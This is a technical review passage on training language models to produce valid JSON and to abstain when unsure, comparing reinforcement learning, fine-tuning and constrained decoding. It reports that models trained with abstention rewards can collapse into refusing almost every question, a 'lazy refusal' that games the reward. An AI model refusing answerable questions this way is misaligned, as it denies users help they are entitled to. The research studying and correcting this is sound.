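Lu and colleagues ran the fullest test of reinforcement learning for producing valid JSON. They lacked good examples for supervised fine-tuning, the obvious choice, because neither automatic generators nor prompted models could supply enough JSON that matched their complex schemas. A validator can check any output against any schema, so they let the model generate the outputs and rewarded the better ones.

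Schema reinforcement learning samples several outputs for each schema and rewards each one using a validator's score combined with a learned reward model's score. The baseline for each output is the average reward of the others in its group. The validator measures the share of tokens that are correct. If the text doesn't parse, the validator splits it at the error and checks what remains. The model also learns to write comments about the structure as it generates the output, using an extension of JSON that allows comments. The validator ignores these comments.

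The table shows the percentage of test schemas for which each model produced valid output when it always chose the most probable token. "Custom formats" adds rules in ordinary language, such as a requirement to encode a given phrase. "Escaped text" is the test with quotation marks and backslashes.

| Model | Complex schemas | Custom formats | Escaped text | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 49.8 | 27.3 | 8.4 | 28.5 |
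| after SFT | 71.7 | 45.5 | 52.2 | 56.5 |
| after reinforcement learning | 82.3 | 66.1 | 69.1 | 72.5 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 64.3 | 33.1 | 12.0 | 36.5 |
| after SFT | 74.6 | 46.6 | 60.6 | 60.6 |
| after reinforcement learning | 90.5 | 78.7 | 69.9 | 79.7 |

Reinforcement learning beat SFT in every reported comparison, but the researchers' difficulty in finding valid examples suggests that SFT had poor training data. Because the starting models already produced valid output for more than a quarter of the schemas, the results show that reinforcement learning can make a format the model occasionally produces much more reliable, which is easier than teaching one it almost never produces.

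Shorter runs with the smaller model, limited to 10,000 samples, show how much each part of the method contributed. Rewarding only completely valid output raised the overall score from 28.5% to 31.2%. The score reached 35.6% with the validator's partial credit and 44.9% with the comments about structure. The comments may have helped more because they changed what the model wrote, while the partial credit changed only how the checker scored it.

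Results for other abilities were mixed. On the full set of tool-calling tests, the larger model scored higher after reinforcement learning (70.1%) than after SFT (52.7%), but the smaller model scored lower (57.0% compared with 64.1%). The smaller model also lost more general knowledge with reinforcement learning than with SFT, although Lu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning preserves general abilities better.

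Hu and Wu report a similar advantage on their recipes, a single small task. Their model reached 89.7% structural accuracy, compared with 65.4% after SFT. The reward for valid JSON levelled off before the reward for correct content began to rise, as one would expect if the model has to learn the format first. *DACA-GRPO* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. It assigns credit more finely within each output, which raised the share of outputs that matched their schema from 69.4% under an earlier reinforcement learning method to 73.6%.

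### Worked examples

Adding a few JSON examples to a prompt can immediately raise the rate of valid output, but it can also change the model's accuracy. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, both Qwen models scored more than 13 percentage points lower with four worked examples than with the question alone. The effect depends on the model, so a developer should measure both validity and accuracy with and without the examples.

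A small SFT set teaches the model more than the format. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on short, high-quality mathematical solutions before reinforcement learning. Accuracy started higher than in a run from the base model but levelled off lower. Final accuracy was lower after 500 steps of SFT than after 100, and the model learned to check its own work less often. Rahman and colleagues found that SFT on solutions with explicit reasoning helped a Llama model generalise when training data were scarce or rewards unreliable, while SFT on final solutions to the same problems didn't.

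For a developer who wants only a format, both results favour brief SFT on examples that leave the reasoning unchanged. One way to build them is to take the model's own correct answers and have a program rewrite the last part as JSON. In the Bologna example, the program would only have to find the name and the year in the prose.

### Constrained decoding

A decoder can also make invalid output impossible. At each step, constrained decoding works out which tokens could still lead to a valid text, sets the probability of all the others to zero and rescales the rest. If $Z_t$ is the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens at step $t$, an allowed token gets the probability

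$$\pi^{G}_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{Z_t},$$

where $G$ stands for the grammar, the set of rules that defines valid output. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that every output that ends normally under this procedure obeys the grammar. An output that hits a length limit can still break off in the middle.

Sampling with the grammar enforced gives a different distribution from sampling freely and discarding the invalid outputs. Suppose the model has written everything up to the founding year, and only two tokens remain, a value and a closing brace. The model chooses `null`, for an unknown year, 60% of the time and `1088` 40% of the time. After `null` it usually adds an explanation, which the grammar forbids, and closes the brace only 10% of the time. After `1088` it closes the brace 90% of the time.

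| Output | Model's own probability | Share of the model's valid outputs | Probability with constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| `null}` | 0.06 | 14% | 60% |
| `1088}` | 0.36 | 86% | 40% |

The grammar allows both values, so the decoder doesn't change their probabilities at the first step. It then forces the brace, however unlikely it was. As a result, the decoder writes `null` more than four times as often as `null` occurs among the model's own valid outputs. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) give an example with 17 equally likely valid strings, where the decoder writes one of them half the time. They train a small model to predict how likely each allowed token is to lead to a valid ending, and use its predictions to adjust the probabilities. This cuts the KL divergence from the correct distribution by a factor of four to five and takes at most 1.25 times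 as long as ordinary constrained decoding.

For reinforcement learning, the difference affects the update. A developer who generates rollouts with the constraint but wants to train the unconstrained model has to weight each output by the importance ratio

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi^{G}_\theta(y \mid x)} = \prod_t Z_t.$$

This ratio is 0.1 for `null}` and 0.9 for `1088}`. For a complete JSON answer to the Bologna prompt, it is at most 0.0001, because the opening brace alone contributes a factor of 0.0001. As with examples in the prompt, the ratio cancels the gain from sampling the behaviour more often.

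If the constraint will also be in place after training, the developer can treat the constrained model as the policy and use $\pi^{G}_\theta$ in the update, which is on-policy and needs no ratio. But when the grammar allows only one token, that token has a constrained probability of 1 whatever the weights are, so its gradient is zero. The model can therefore learn to prefer `1088` to `null` without becoming any more likely to open or close a brace without the constraint. If the developer then removes the constraint, the model may go back to writing prose.

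*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) generates rollouts with the constraint but computes rewards and updates from unconstrained probabilities, without the ratio. It does this because rescaling can give a high probability to a valid text that the model would almost never write, once the decoder has removed the alternatives. The rewards, which need no labelled answers, measure how likely the output is given the input and how well a fixed copy of the model can reconstruct the input from the output. On three tasks with Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the method averaged 9.8 points higher than constrained decoding without training.

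Even this method may not teach the model to start a JSON text. Every output in a group begins with the same forced brace, and the advantages in a group add up to zero, so the updates to that brace's probability cancel. All the rollouts follow the format, so there are no failures to compare them with. This doesn't matter for Tuccio and colleagues, who want better content within a fixed format and keep the constraint on at test time. A developer who wants the model to write JSON without the constraint could first use the constraint to generate correct outputs and run SFT on them, just as with outputs generated from a prompt with examples.

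### When a decoder is enough

If the developer controls the decoder and needs only correct syntax, constrained decoding makes training unnecessary. In Hu and Wu's comparison, a constrained decoding tool called Outlines produced valid JSON every time, while their trained model did so 92.1% of the time. They found that Outlines made generation up to six times slower. The slowdown depends on the tool and the grammar, however, and Özgü and colleagues describe the overhead of masking tokens as minimal.

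A decoder can't make the content correct. A schema that asks for a string and a whole number accepts `{"name": "University of Bologna", "founded": 1808}`, although the year is wrong. A general JSON grammar also can't enforce a rule that is written only as prose in the schema's description, like those in the custom-format tests of Lu and colleagues. The decoder may make the content worse if the model's most likely answers all begin with forbidden tokens and the model has to continue from a token to which it gave a very low probability.

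Training is therefore worthwhile when the content is poor, when the rules are too complicated for a grammar, or when the model will run on software without constrained decoding. For a simple format that the model almost never uses, a few examples and a short SFT stage are the easiest way to make it common. Reinforcement learning is more useful for schemas like those of Lu and colleagues, where valid examples are hard to obtain but a program can check every attempt and some attempts already succeed.

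## Teaching a model to say it does not know

Abstention is harder to specify than a format such as JSON, which a developer usually wants on every prompt. The model should say "I don't know" to some questions and answer the rest, so the reward has to favour abstaining when an answer would probably be wrong and answering otherwise.

### When abstaining pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention $c$. If the model's chance of being right is $q$, answering earns $q$ on average, so abstaining pays when $q < c$. Some researchers give a wrong answer −1 and an abstention $r$. Answering then earns $q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$ on average, and abstaining pays when

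$$q < \frac{1+r}{2}.$$

The two scales are equivalent, because adding 1 to every reward on the second and halving the result gives the first, with $c = (1+r)/2$. GRPO computes the same advantages on either scale because it rescales the rewards within each group.

A checker that rewards only correct answers sets $c$ to 0, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns more on average than an abstention. In the softmax model used earlier, the gradient on the logit of an abstention that earns nothing is $-p_k J$, which is negative on every question the model sometimes gets right. The question about Marta's notebooks has no correct numerical answer, so every reply to it earns 0 and its group contributes no gradient. Training on answerable questions discourages abstaining, and this effect can carry over to Marta's question because the weights are shared.

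This fits the drop in refusals that *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* reports, and later results are mostly consistent with it. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three models on complete problems with a reward for correct answers, then tested them on problems with a missing premise. They scored each response by how openly it dealt with the missing premise. The score fell from 22.8 to 8.7 for Qwen3-8B and from 29.2 to 5.3 for Qwen3-14B, but rose from 3.3 to 6.2 for Llama-3.1-8B. A separate score for plain refusals rose slightly on two other test sets, so the Qwen models may have lost mainly the more helpful responses, such as asking for the missing number.

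In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) removed the unanswerable questions from their training data. The resulting model refused 4.4% of unanswerable test questions, down from 9.4% before training. That run also penalised abstaining on answerable questions, so the model had a stronger incentive to answer than a correctness reward alone would give.

### A reward for something the model hardly ever says

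Rewarding a model for abstaining doesn't help if it never abstains in its rollouts. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* with Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model. Their prompt for mathematics problems told the model to answer only if it was certain and otherwise to put "I don't know" in the answer box. They trained it using GRPO in groups of 8, with rewards of 1, $r$ and −1. In another version, they first ran SFT on data that paired each question the model had got wrong with "I don't know". The table shows the results in per cent.

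| Training | $r$ | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.0 | 54.0 | 0.03 |
| Reinforcement learning only | −0.25 | 66.0 | 34.0 | 0.0 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | −0.25 | 8.6 | 10.1 | 81.2 |

If a model abstains in 0.03% of its responses, about 0.24% of groups of 8 contain an abstention. One pass through roughly 8,000 training questions would produce about 19 such groups, fewer than the roughly 35 successful groups that gave a 50% chance of take-off in the puzzle world of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues. Not all 19 would count as successes, because training reinforces an abstention only when its reward is above its group's average. Jha and colleagues attribute the difficulty to insufficient exploration.

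The pattern was different on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, where "I don't know" was a fifth option. Before training, Granite chose it 6.6% of the time and Qwen-3-4B-Instruct 7.3%, so more than 40% of groups of 8 sampled answers would contain it. After reinforcement learning without any SFT, how often the models chose it depended heavily on the reward.

| $r$ | Abstaining pays below | Granite abstained | Qwen abstained |
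|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7.0% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78.0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100.0% | 41.0% |

The thresholds explain much of this. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so abstaining gains nothing at $r = -0.5$, and both models stopped abstaining. Granite answered 46.8% of the questions correctly when it had no fifth option. That is below the thresholds for $r = 0$ and $r = 0.3$, so if Granite can't tell which questions it will get right, its best policy at those rewards is to abstain every time. Qwen's accuracy was 67.5%, just above the highest threshold. Jha and colleagues say that larger models are more robust to the abstention reward, but Qwen may have kept answering because it was right more often.

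The second table also makes the mathematics result harder to interpret. With $r = -0.25$, abstention barely rose on the multiple-choice questions, even though it was common enough to learn from. The same reward might also have failed to raise it on mathematics problems, even if the model had abstained often. A run on mathematics with $r = 0$ or 0.3 and no SFT would show whether the low reward or the rarity of abstention was responsible, but Jha and colleagues report no such run.

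The measurements are also too coarse for such low rates. The researchers describe a test set of around 100 questions, where one abstention would be about 1%, so the 0.03% figure must come from a larger set. If the 0.0% after training comes from 100 questions, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, a hundred times the starting rate. Both models are instruction-tuned, and a base model might abstain more or less often under the same prompt.

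The model that abstained 81.2% of the time did worse on the reward used in training than the model trained without SFT, averaging −0.22 per question compared with 0.32. The SFT stage also seems to have made the model worse at mathematics. With $r = -0.95$, the model that began with SFT answered about 95% of the questions but got only 25.2% of all questions right, compared with 46.0% before any training.

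### How abstention takes over

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by abstaining on everything. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The model could search for up to 20 turns, and the prompt allowed it to abstain by replying "not enough information". When a correct answer earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0, the model abstained on 1.7% of the test questions and answered 49.3% correctly. When abstaining earned 0.05, it abstained on 99.9% and answered none correctly.

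A reward of 0.05 should make refusing worthwhile only on questions the model has less than a 5% chance of answering correctly. Constant refusal earns 0.05 per question, a tenth of what the other run earned by answering, so the collapsed policy was far from the best available. Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to "lazy refusal". A refusal takes a few words, while a correct answer takes a series of successful searches.

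GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably contributes too. In a group of 16 rollouts with 15 wrong answers, which earn 0, and one refusal, which earns 0.05, the refusal's advantage is 3.87. A lone correct answer with a reward of 1 would get the same advantage, because the division removes the difference in scale. If the refusal also earned 0, every advantage in the group would be zero, so raising its reward from 0 to 0.05 has a very large effect.

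Dividing by the group's standard deviation can even favour refusal where answering earns more reward on average. Suppose the model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, and an attempt therefore earns twice as much on average as a refusal. Among groups of 16 with one refusal, about a fifth contain 15 wrong answers, and the refusal in those groups gets an advantage of 3.87. In the other groups, its advantage is negative but much smaller in size. The refusal's average advantage across all groups with one refusal is about +0.6, whereas it would be slightly negative without the division.

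Once refusals fill nearly every group, it is difficult for the model to learn to answer again. A single answer among 15 refusals gets an advantage of +3.87 if it is right and −3.87 if it is wrong, so training makes answering more likely only if the model is right more than half the time. This in effect raises the accuracy threshold for answering from 5% to 50%. These calculations cover only the reward for the final answer, and the full training recipe also rewarded good citations.

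Refusing also generalizes easily because the same short reply fits every question, while correct answers differ and each requires its own searches. Every rewarded refusal reinforces the same few words, so rewarding refusals on questions the model can't answer may also make it refuse more often on questions it can. Such transfer would be harmful here, though it helped the models in the puzzle world.

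Zhang and colleagues prevented the collapse with a cold start, first fine-tuning the model on 5,000 successful search sessions generated by a stronger model. With a refusal reward of 0.2, the cold-started model refused 23.9% of questions and answered 48.8% correctly, while the model without a cold start refused 92.1% and answered none correctly. Even with a refusal reward of 0.8, the cold-started model refused only 44.1%. A model that succeeds more often produces fewer groups in which every answer is wrong, and training on those groups pushes it most strongly towards refusal.

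The researchers also tried making 30% of the training data unanswerable questions. Without a cold start, this raised refusals on the test questions from 0.5% to 52.2% and lowered accuracy from 47.2% to 30.5%. After a cold start, it raised refusals only from 0.2% to 1.8%. The researchers call this second result stubborn overconfidence, but a model that had learned to refuse only unanswerable questions would also refuse very few of the test questions, because the three test sets are ordinary question-answering benchmarks.

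The AWA-RL method adjusts the refusal reward for each question. An earlier model, trained without an option to refuse, first attempts every training question, which gives an estimated success rate $p_i$ for each one. The reward for refusing is then $1 - p_i^{\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.2$, refusing has a higher expected reward than answering on questions the model gets right less than about a quarter of the time. The method also lowers the refusal reward when the share of refusals in recent batches is too high and raises it when the share is too low.

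With this method and $\gamma = 0.2$, even the model without a cold start settled at 24.6% refusals and 45.9% correct answers. After a cold start, the method cut wrong answers from 43.6% to 27.9% of all questions, while correct answers fell from 55.2% to 52.9%. The method needs an extra pass over the training questions to estimate the success rates. The evidence comes from one 7-billion-parameter model and one type of task.

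### An objective that keeps both options open

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, trace the collapse to the expected-reward objective itself. They divide outcomes into success, fallback (which can be an abstention) and error, with probabilities $p_S$, $p_F$ and $p_E$ and rewards of 1, $c$ and 0. The expected reward is $p_S + c\,p_F$, and they prove that if any outcome $o$ has probability $p_o$, then

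$$\|\nabla_\theta (p_S + c\,p_F)\| \le G\,(1-p_o),$$

where $G$ depends on the model and the maximum length of its outputs. If the model abstains 99.9% of the time, the gradient is at most a thousandth of $G$. The proof rewrites the gradient near constant abstention as a sum of two terms, one multiplied by $p_S$ and the other by $p_E$, and both probabilities are then close to zero. Razin and colleagues proved a similar result for any model whose outputs nearly all earn the same reward.

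Their method, GracefulRL, maximises logarithms instead:

$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\,\log(1-p_E).$$

The first term keeps success from becoming too rare, and the second keeps errors from becoming too common. When the model abstains almost every time, the logarithm cancels the factor $p_S$ that made the ordinary gradient vanish. The proof also assumes that some small change in the model's weights can still make success more likely.

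The new objective changes what the best policy does. Suppose the model's chance of being right on a question is $q$, and it answers a share $a$ of the time. Then $p_S = aq$ and $p_E = a(1-q)$, and the objective is highest at

$$a = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{1-c}{1-q}\right\}.$$

Under both the ordinary reward and the logarithmic objective, the model should always answer when $q \ge c$. When $q < c$, it should always abstain under the ordinary reward but still answer sometimes under the logarithmic objective. With $c = 0.4$ and $q = 0.1$, for example, the logarithmic objective is highest when the model answers two thirds of the time. Some of these answers will probably be wrong, but the others keep successes in the rollouts. This calculation treats $q$ as fixed, but when a model reasons before answering, $q$ may drop partway through if the model gets stuck.

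With ordinary policy gradient and $c = 0.4$, one success in a group with 31 abstentions gets an advantage of 0.58, while 16 successes in a group with 16 abstentions get a combined advantage of 4.8. GracefulRL, with the smoothing used for the language models, gives 0.29 and 0.28, so a single success counts for about as much as 16 successes combined. A group that contains only errors, or only abstentions, still doesn't change the model. The theorem covers exact gradients, so training from samples still has to wait for a first success or a first abstention.

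Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems at five levels of $c$ from 0 to 0.8, and each prompt included a sentence telling the model how cautious to be. On AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, the model's error rate was 8.9% at the most cautious setting, compared with 79.1% at $c = 0$, while its success rate was only 3.1 percentage points lower. Assuming the model answered every problem at $c = 0$, about 21% of its answers were right at that setting, compared with about two thirds at the most cautious one.

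They used no SFT, so the abstentions had to come from the prompt. In each prompt, the model was instructed to box its answer if it was confident and to box "I don't know" if it wasn't confident or couldn't solve the problem. They don't report how often the untrained models abstained. Jha and colleagues gave Granite a very similar instruction and got an abstention rate of 0.03%, so the wording alone doesn't guarantee a usable base rate. The Qwen3 base models may have followed the instruction more often, and the training used larger groups, of 32. The instruction was still in the prompt during testing, so the results don't show whether the model would abstain without being offered the option.

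Standard methods did much worse in the same settings. One of them, RLOO, is a policy-gradient method that compares each rollout with the average of the others. With $c = 0.4$, Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained with RLOO ended up abstaining on every training problem. Trained with GracefulRL, it solved 21% of them and abstained on 58%. RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so that division can't be the only cause of collapse.

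Another test used a maze in which a small network could either search for the goal or walk to a safe square nearby. With RLOO, a safe-square reward of 0.1 made the network stop using the square, a reward of 0.2 gave a mixture of the two behaviours that soon stopped improving, and any reward of 0.3 or more made it go to the square every time. Entropy bonuses didn't help, and Osband's gated method had fewer successes at a given error rate than GracefulRL. GracefulRL collapsed at $c = 0.8$ with 16 or 32 rollouts, but not with 64.

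An alternative is to keep the abstention reward $c$ at a fixed fraction of the model's current success rate, so that abstaining never earns more than answering does on average. In mathematics, the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way almost stopped abstaining after about 260 steps, and the 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate reached about 30% before falling below 0.5% around step 850. AWA-RL raises the reward when abstentions become scarce, but it has to do so before they disappear from the rollouts.

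A fallback reward can also increase success. Arora and colleagues trained a model to play Minesweeper, counting a game as a fallback if it ended with no mine hit but some safe squares still hidden. With $c = 0.5$, the model won 77.4% of games and lost 6.0% to errors, compared with 67.4% and 17.0% without a fallback reward. They suggest that playing safely led the model to positions that were easier to win from.

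### What a cold start adds

Liang and colleagues compared training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with and without a cold start. On unanswerable questions, the model had to say "I don't know" and then explain what was missing. Abstaining on these questions earned a reward of 0.3, and a correct explanation earned another 0.7. Abstaining on an answerable question incurred a penalty of 1. The table gives the results in per cent, and its third column counts only abstentions followed by a correct explanation.

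| Training | Abstained, unanswerable | Explained correctly | Abstained, answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 | 0.6 | 18.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 65.1 | 8.5 | 12.5 |
| SFT only | 51.9 | 37.0 | 17.3 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 68.1 | 55.1 | 20.4 |

Reinforcement learning taught the model to abstain almost as well without SFT as with it. In the same run without SFT, explanations improved much less than they did when SFT came first. The difference in base rates may explain this. At a base rate of 9.4%, about 79% of groups of 16 would contain an abstention, but at 0.6% only about 9% would contain a correct explanation. The rates in the table come from the test set and may differ on the training prompts.

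The model could produce the explanations but rarely did. Five worked examples in the prompt, one of them unanswerable, raised abstention on unanswerable questions to 59.2% and correct explanations to 44.4% without any training. After SFT on 4,600 examples written by a much larger model, the model scored slightly lower on both measures, but it abstained on fewer answerable questions (17.3% compared with 23.2%).

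Tong and colleagues distinguish five responses to a missing premise and give each its own reward. For the question about Marta's notebooks, they would be:

| Response | Example | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | "How many notebooks did she buy?" | 1 |
| Conditional answer | "20 − 2n euros, if she bought n notebooks" | 0.6 |
| Abstention | "There isn't enough information." | 0.3 |
| Stated assumption | "Assuming four notebooks, 12 euros" | −0.3 |
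| Unstated assumption | "12 euros" | −1 |

About 30% of the training problems lacked a premise. On a benchmark of 274 such problems, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 22.8 after a cold start to 51.7 after reinforcement learning. Without the cold start, the model still learned, but more slowly, and its final score was lower. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct began reinforcement learning without this cold start, and its score rose from 3.3 to 53.6.

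Abstention became common early in training, while asking and conditional answers increased gradually and replaced some of the abstentions. Useful questions are probably rarer at first, as well as harder, because they have to name the missing quantity, whereas an abstention uses the same few words each time. This order is a reason to give abstention less than the full reward, since the reward would not favour asking over abstaining if both earned the same.

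The margin over simpler training was small. A model trained only to say "I don't know" to unanswerable problems scored 48.7 on the same benchmark. GPT-5 did the scoring with the same categories as the reward, which favours the method trained on them.

### Saying the words and knowing when to say them

A cold start can make a model abstain more often without making it better at choosing which questions to abstain on. Accuracy on the questions the model does answer can distinguish the two effects. It rises if the model abstains where it would have been wrong, and stays the same if the model abstains at random. The table applies this test to the results of Jha and colleagues, with figures in per cent.

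| Model and task | Training | Abstained | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite, mathematics | None | 0.03 | 46 |
| | SFT on its own errors, then RL, $r = -0.25$ | 81 | 46 |
| Granite, multiple choice | None | 7 | 48 |
| | RL only, $r = 0$ | 78 | 71 |
| | SFT on random abstentions, then RL, $r = 0$ | 73 | 48 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | None | 7 | 71 |
| | RL only, $r = 0.3$ | 41 | 82 |
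| | SFT on random abstentions, then RL, $r = 0.1$ | 21 | 65 |

The model abstained more often in all three cases with SFT but was no more accurate when it answered, whereas accuracy on the answered questions rose in both cases without SFT. These differences could partly be chance, since the test set had about 100 questions and Granite's 71% is based on only about 21 answers. Fine-tuning may also have made the model less accurate in general, which would hide any improvement in choosing when to abstain.

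The result for the random abstentions is unsurprising. Jha and colleagues replaced 30% of the correct answers with "I don't know" regardless of difficulty, so those examples contained no information about when to abstain. The SFT data based on the model's own errors should have worked better, and they suggest that it contained too many abstentions. They report that about 60% of answers were abstentions after that stage, and propose keeping the share between 20% and 30%.

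Labels based on a model's errors also go out of date as the model improves. Reinforcement learning alone raised Granite's accuracy on mathematics from 46% to 66%, so many questions that the starting model got wrong would have become solvable during training. SFT examples that pair those questions with "I don't know" teach the model to give up on problems it could have learned to solve. The reward in reinforcement learning does not rely on such fixed labels, because abstaining is compared with the model's current answers within each group.

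SFT can teach a model when to abstain if the reason is visible in the text. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on data with 10% refusals, written by a stronger model, and it then refused 10.9% of test questions. Overall accuracy fell only from 53.0% to 52.5%, so nearly all the refusals replaced wrong answers. The model's context showed that its searches had found too little. Liang and colleagues' starting model abstained twice as often on answerable questions as on unanswerable ones. After SFT alone, it abstained on 17.3% of answerable questions and 51.9% of unanswerable ones. A missing premise looks much the same to any reader, but a question doesn't show whether a particular model can answer it.

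More SFT doesn't necessarily improve the balance between abstaining and answering. Liang and colleagues also fine-tuned on the questions they otherwise used for reinforcement learning, with reasoning written by DeepSeek-V3. The model then abstained on 78.4% of unanswerable questions, the highest rate in their main comparison, but also on 24.1% of answerable ones. It answered 47.1% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 57.2% for the model trained with SFT and reinforcement learning. The reward for answerable questions also mattered. When reinforcement learning didn't penalize needless abstention, the model abstained on 82.4% of unanswerable questions and 36.2% of answerable ones.

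A developer can also train the model to give a confidence score with each answer and have a program withhold answers that score below a chosen threshold, so the model doesn't have to learn to say it does not know. Arora and colleagues compared GracefulRL with a method of this kind that rewards both correct answers and well-calibrated scores. GracefulRL had more successes at any given error rate. In the other method's run with the 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy on AIME peaked around step 400 and then fell, while the scores' calibration kept improving.

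Learning when to abstain in one subject can carry over to others. Arora and colleagues tested their mathematics-trained model on AbstentionBench, which mixes answerable and unanswerable questions from fields such as history, medicine and ethics. Its F1 score for abstention, which penalises both missed and needless abstentions, was 0.472 at $c = 0.2$ and 0.677 at $c = 0.8$, compared with 0.590 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The benchmark counts abstaining on a difficult but answerable question as a mistake, although training had rewarded the model for abstaining on problems it couldn't solve.
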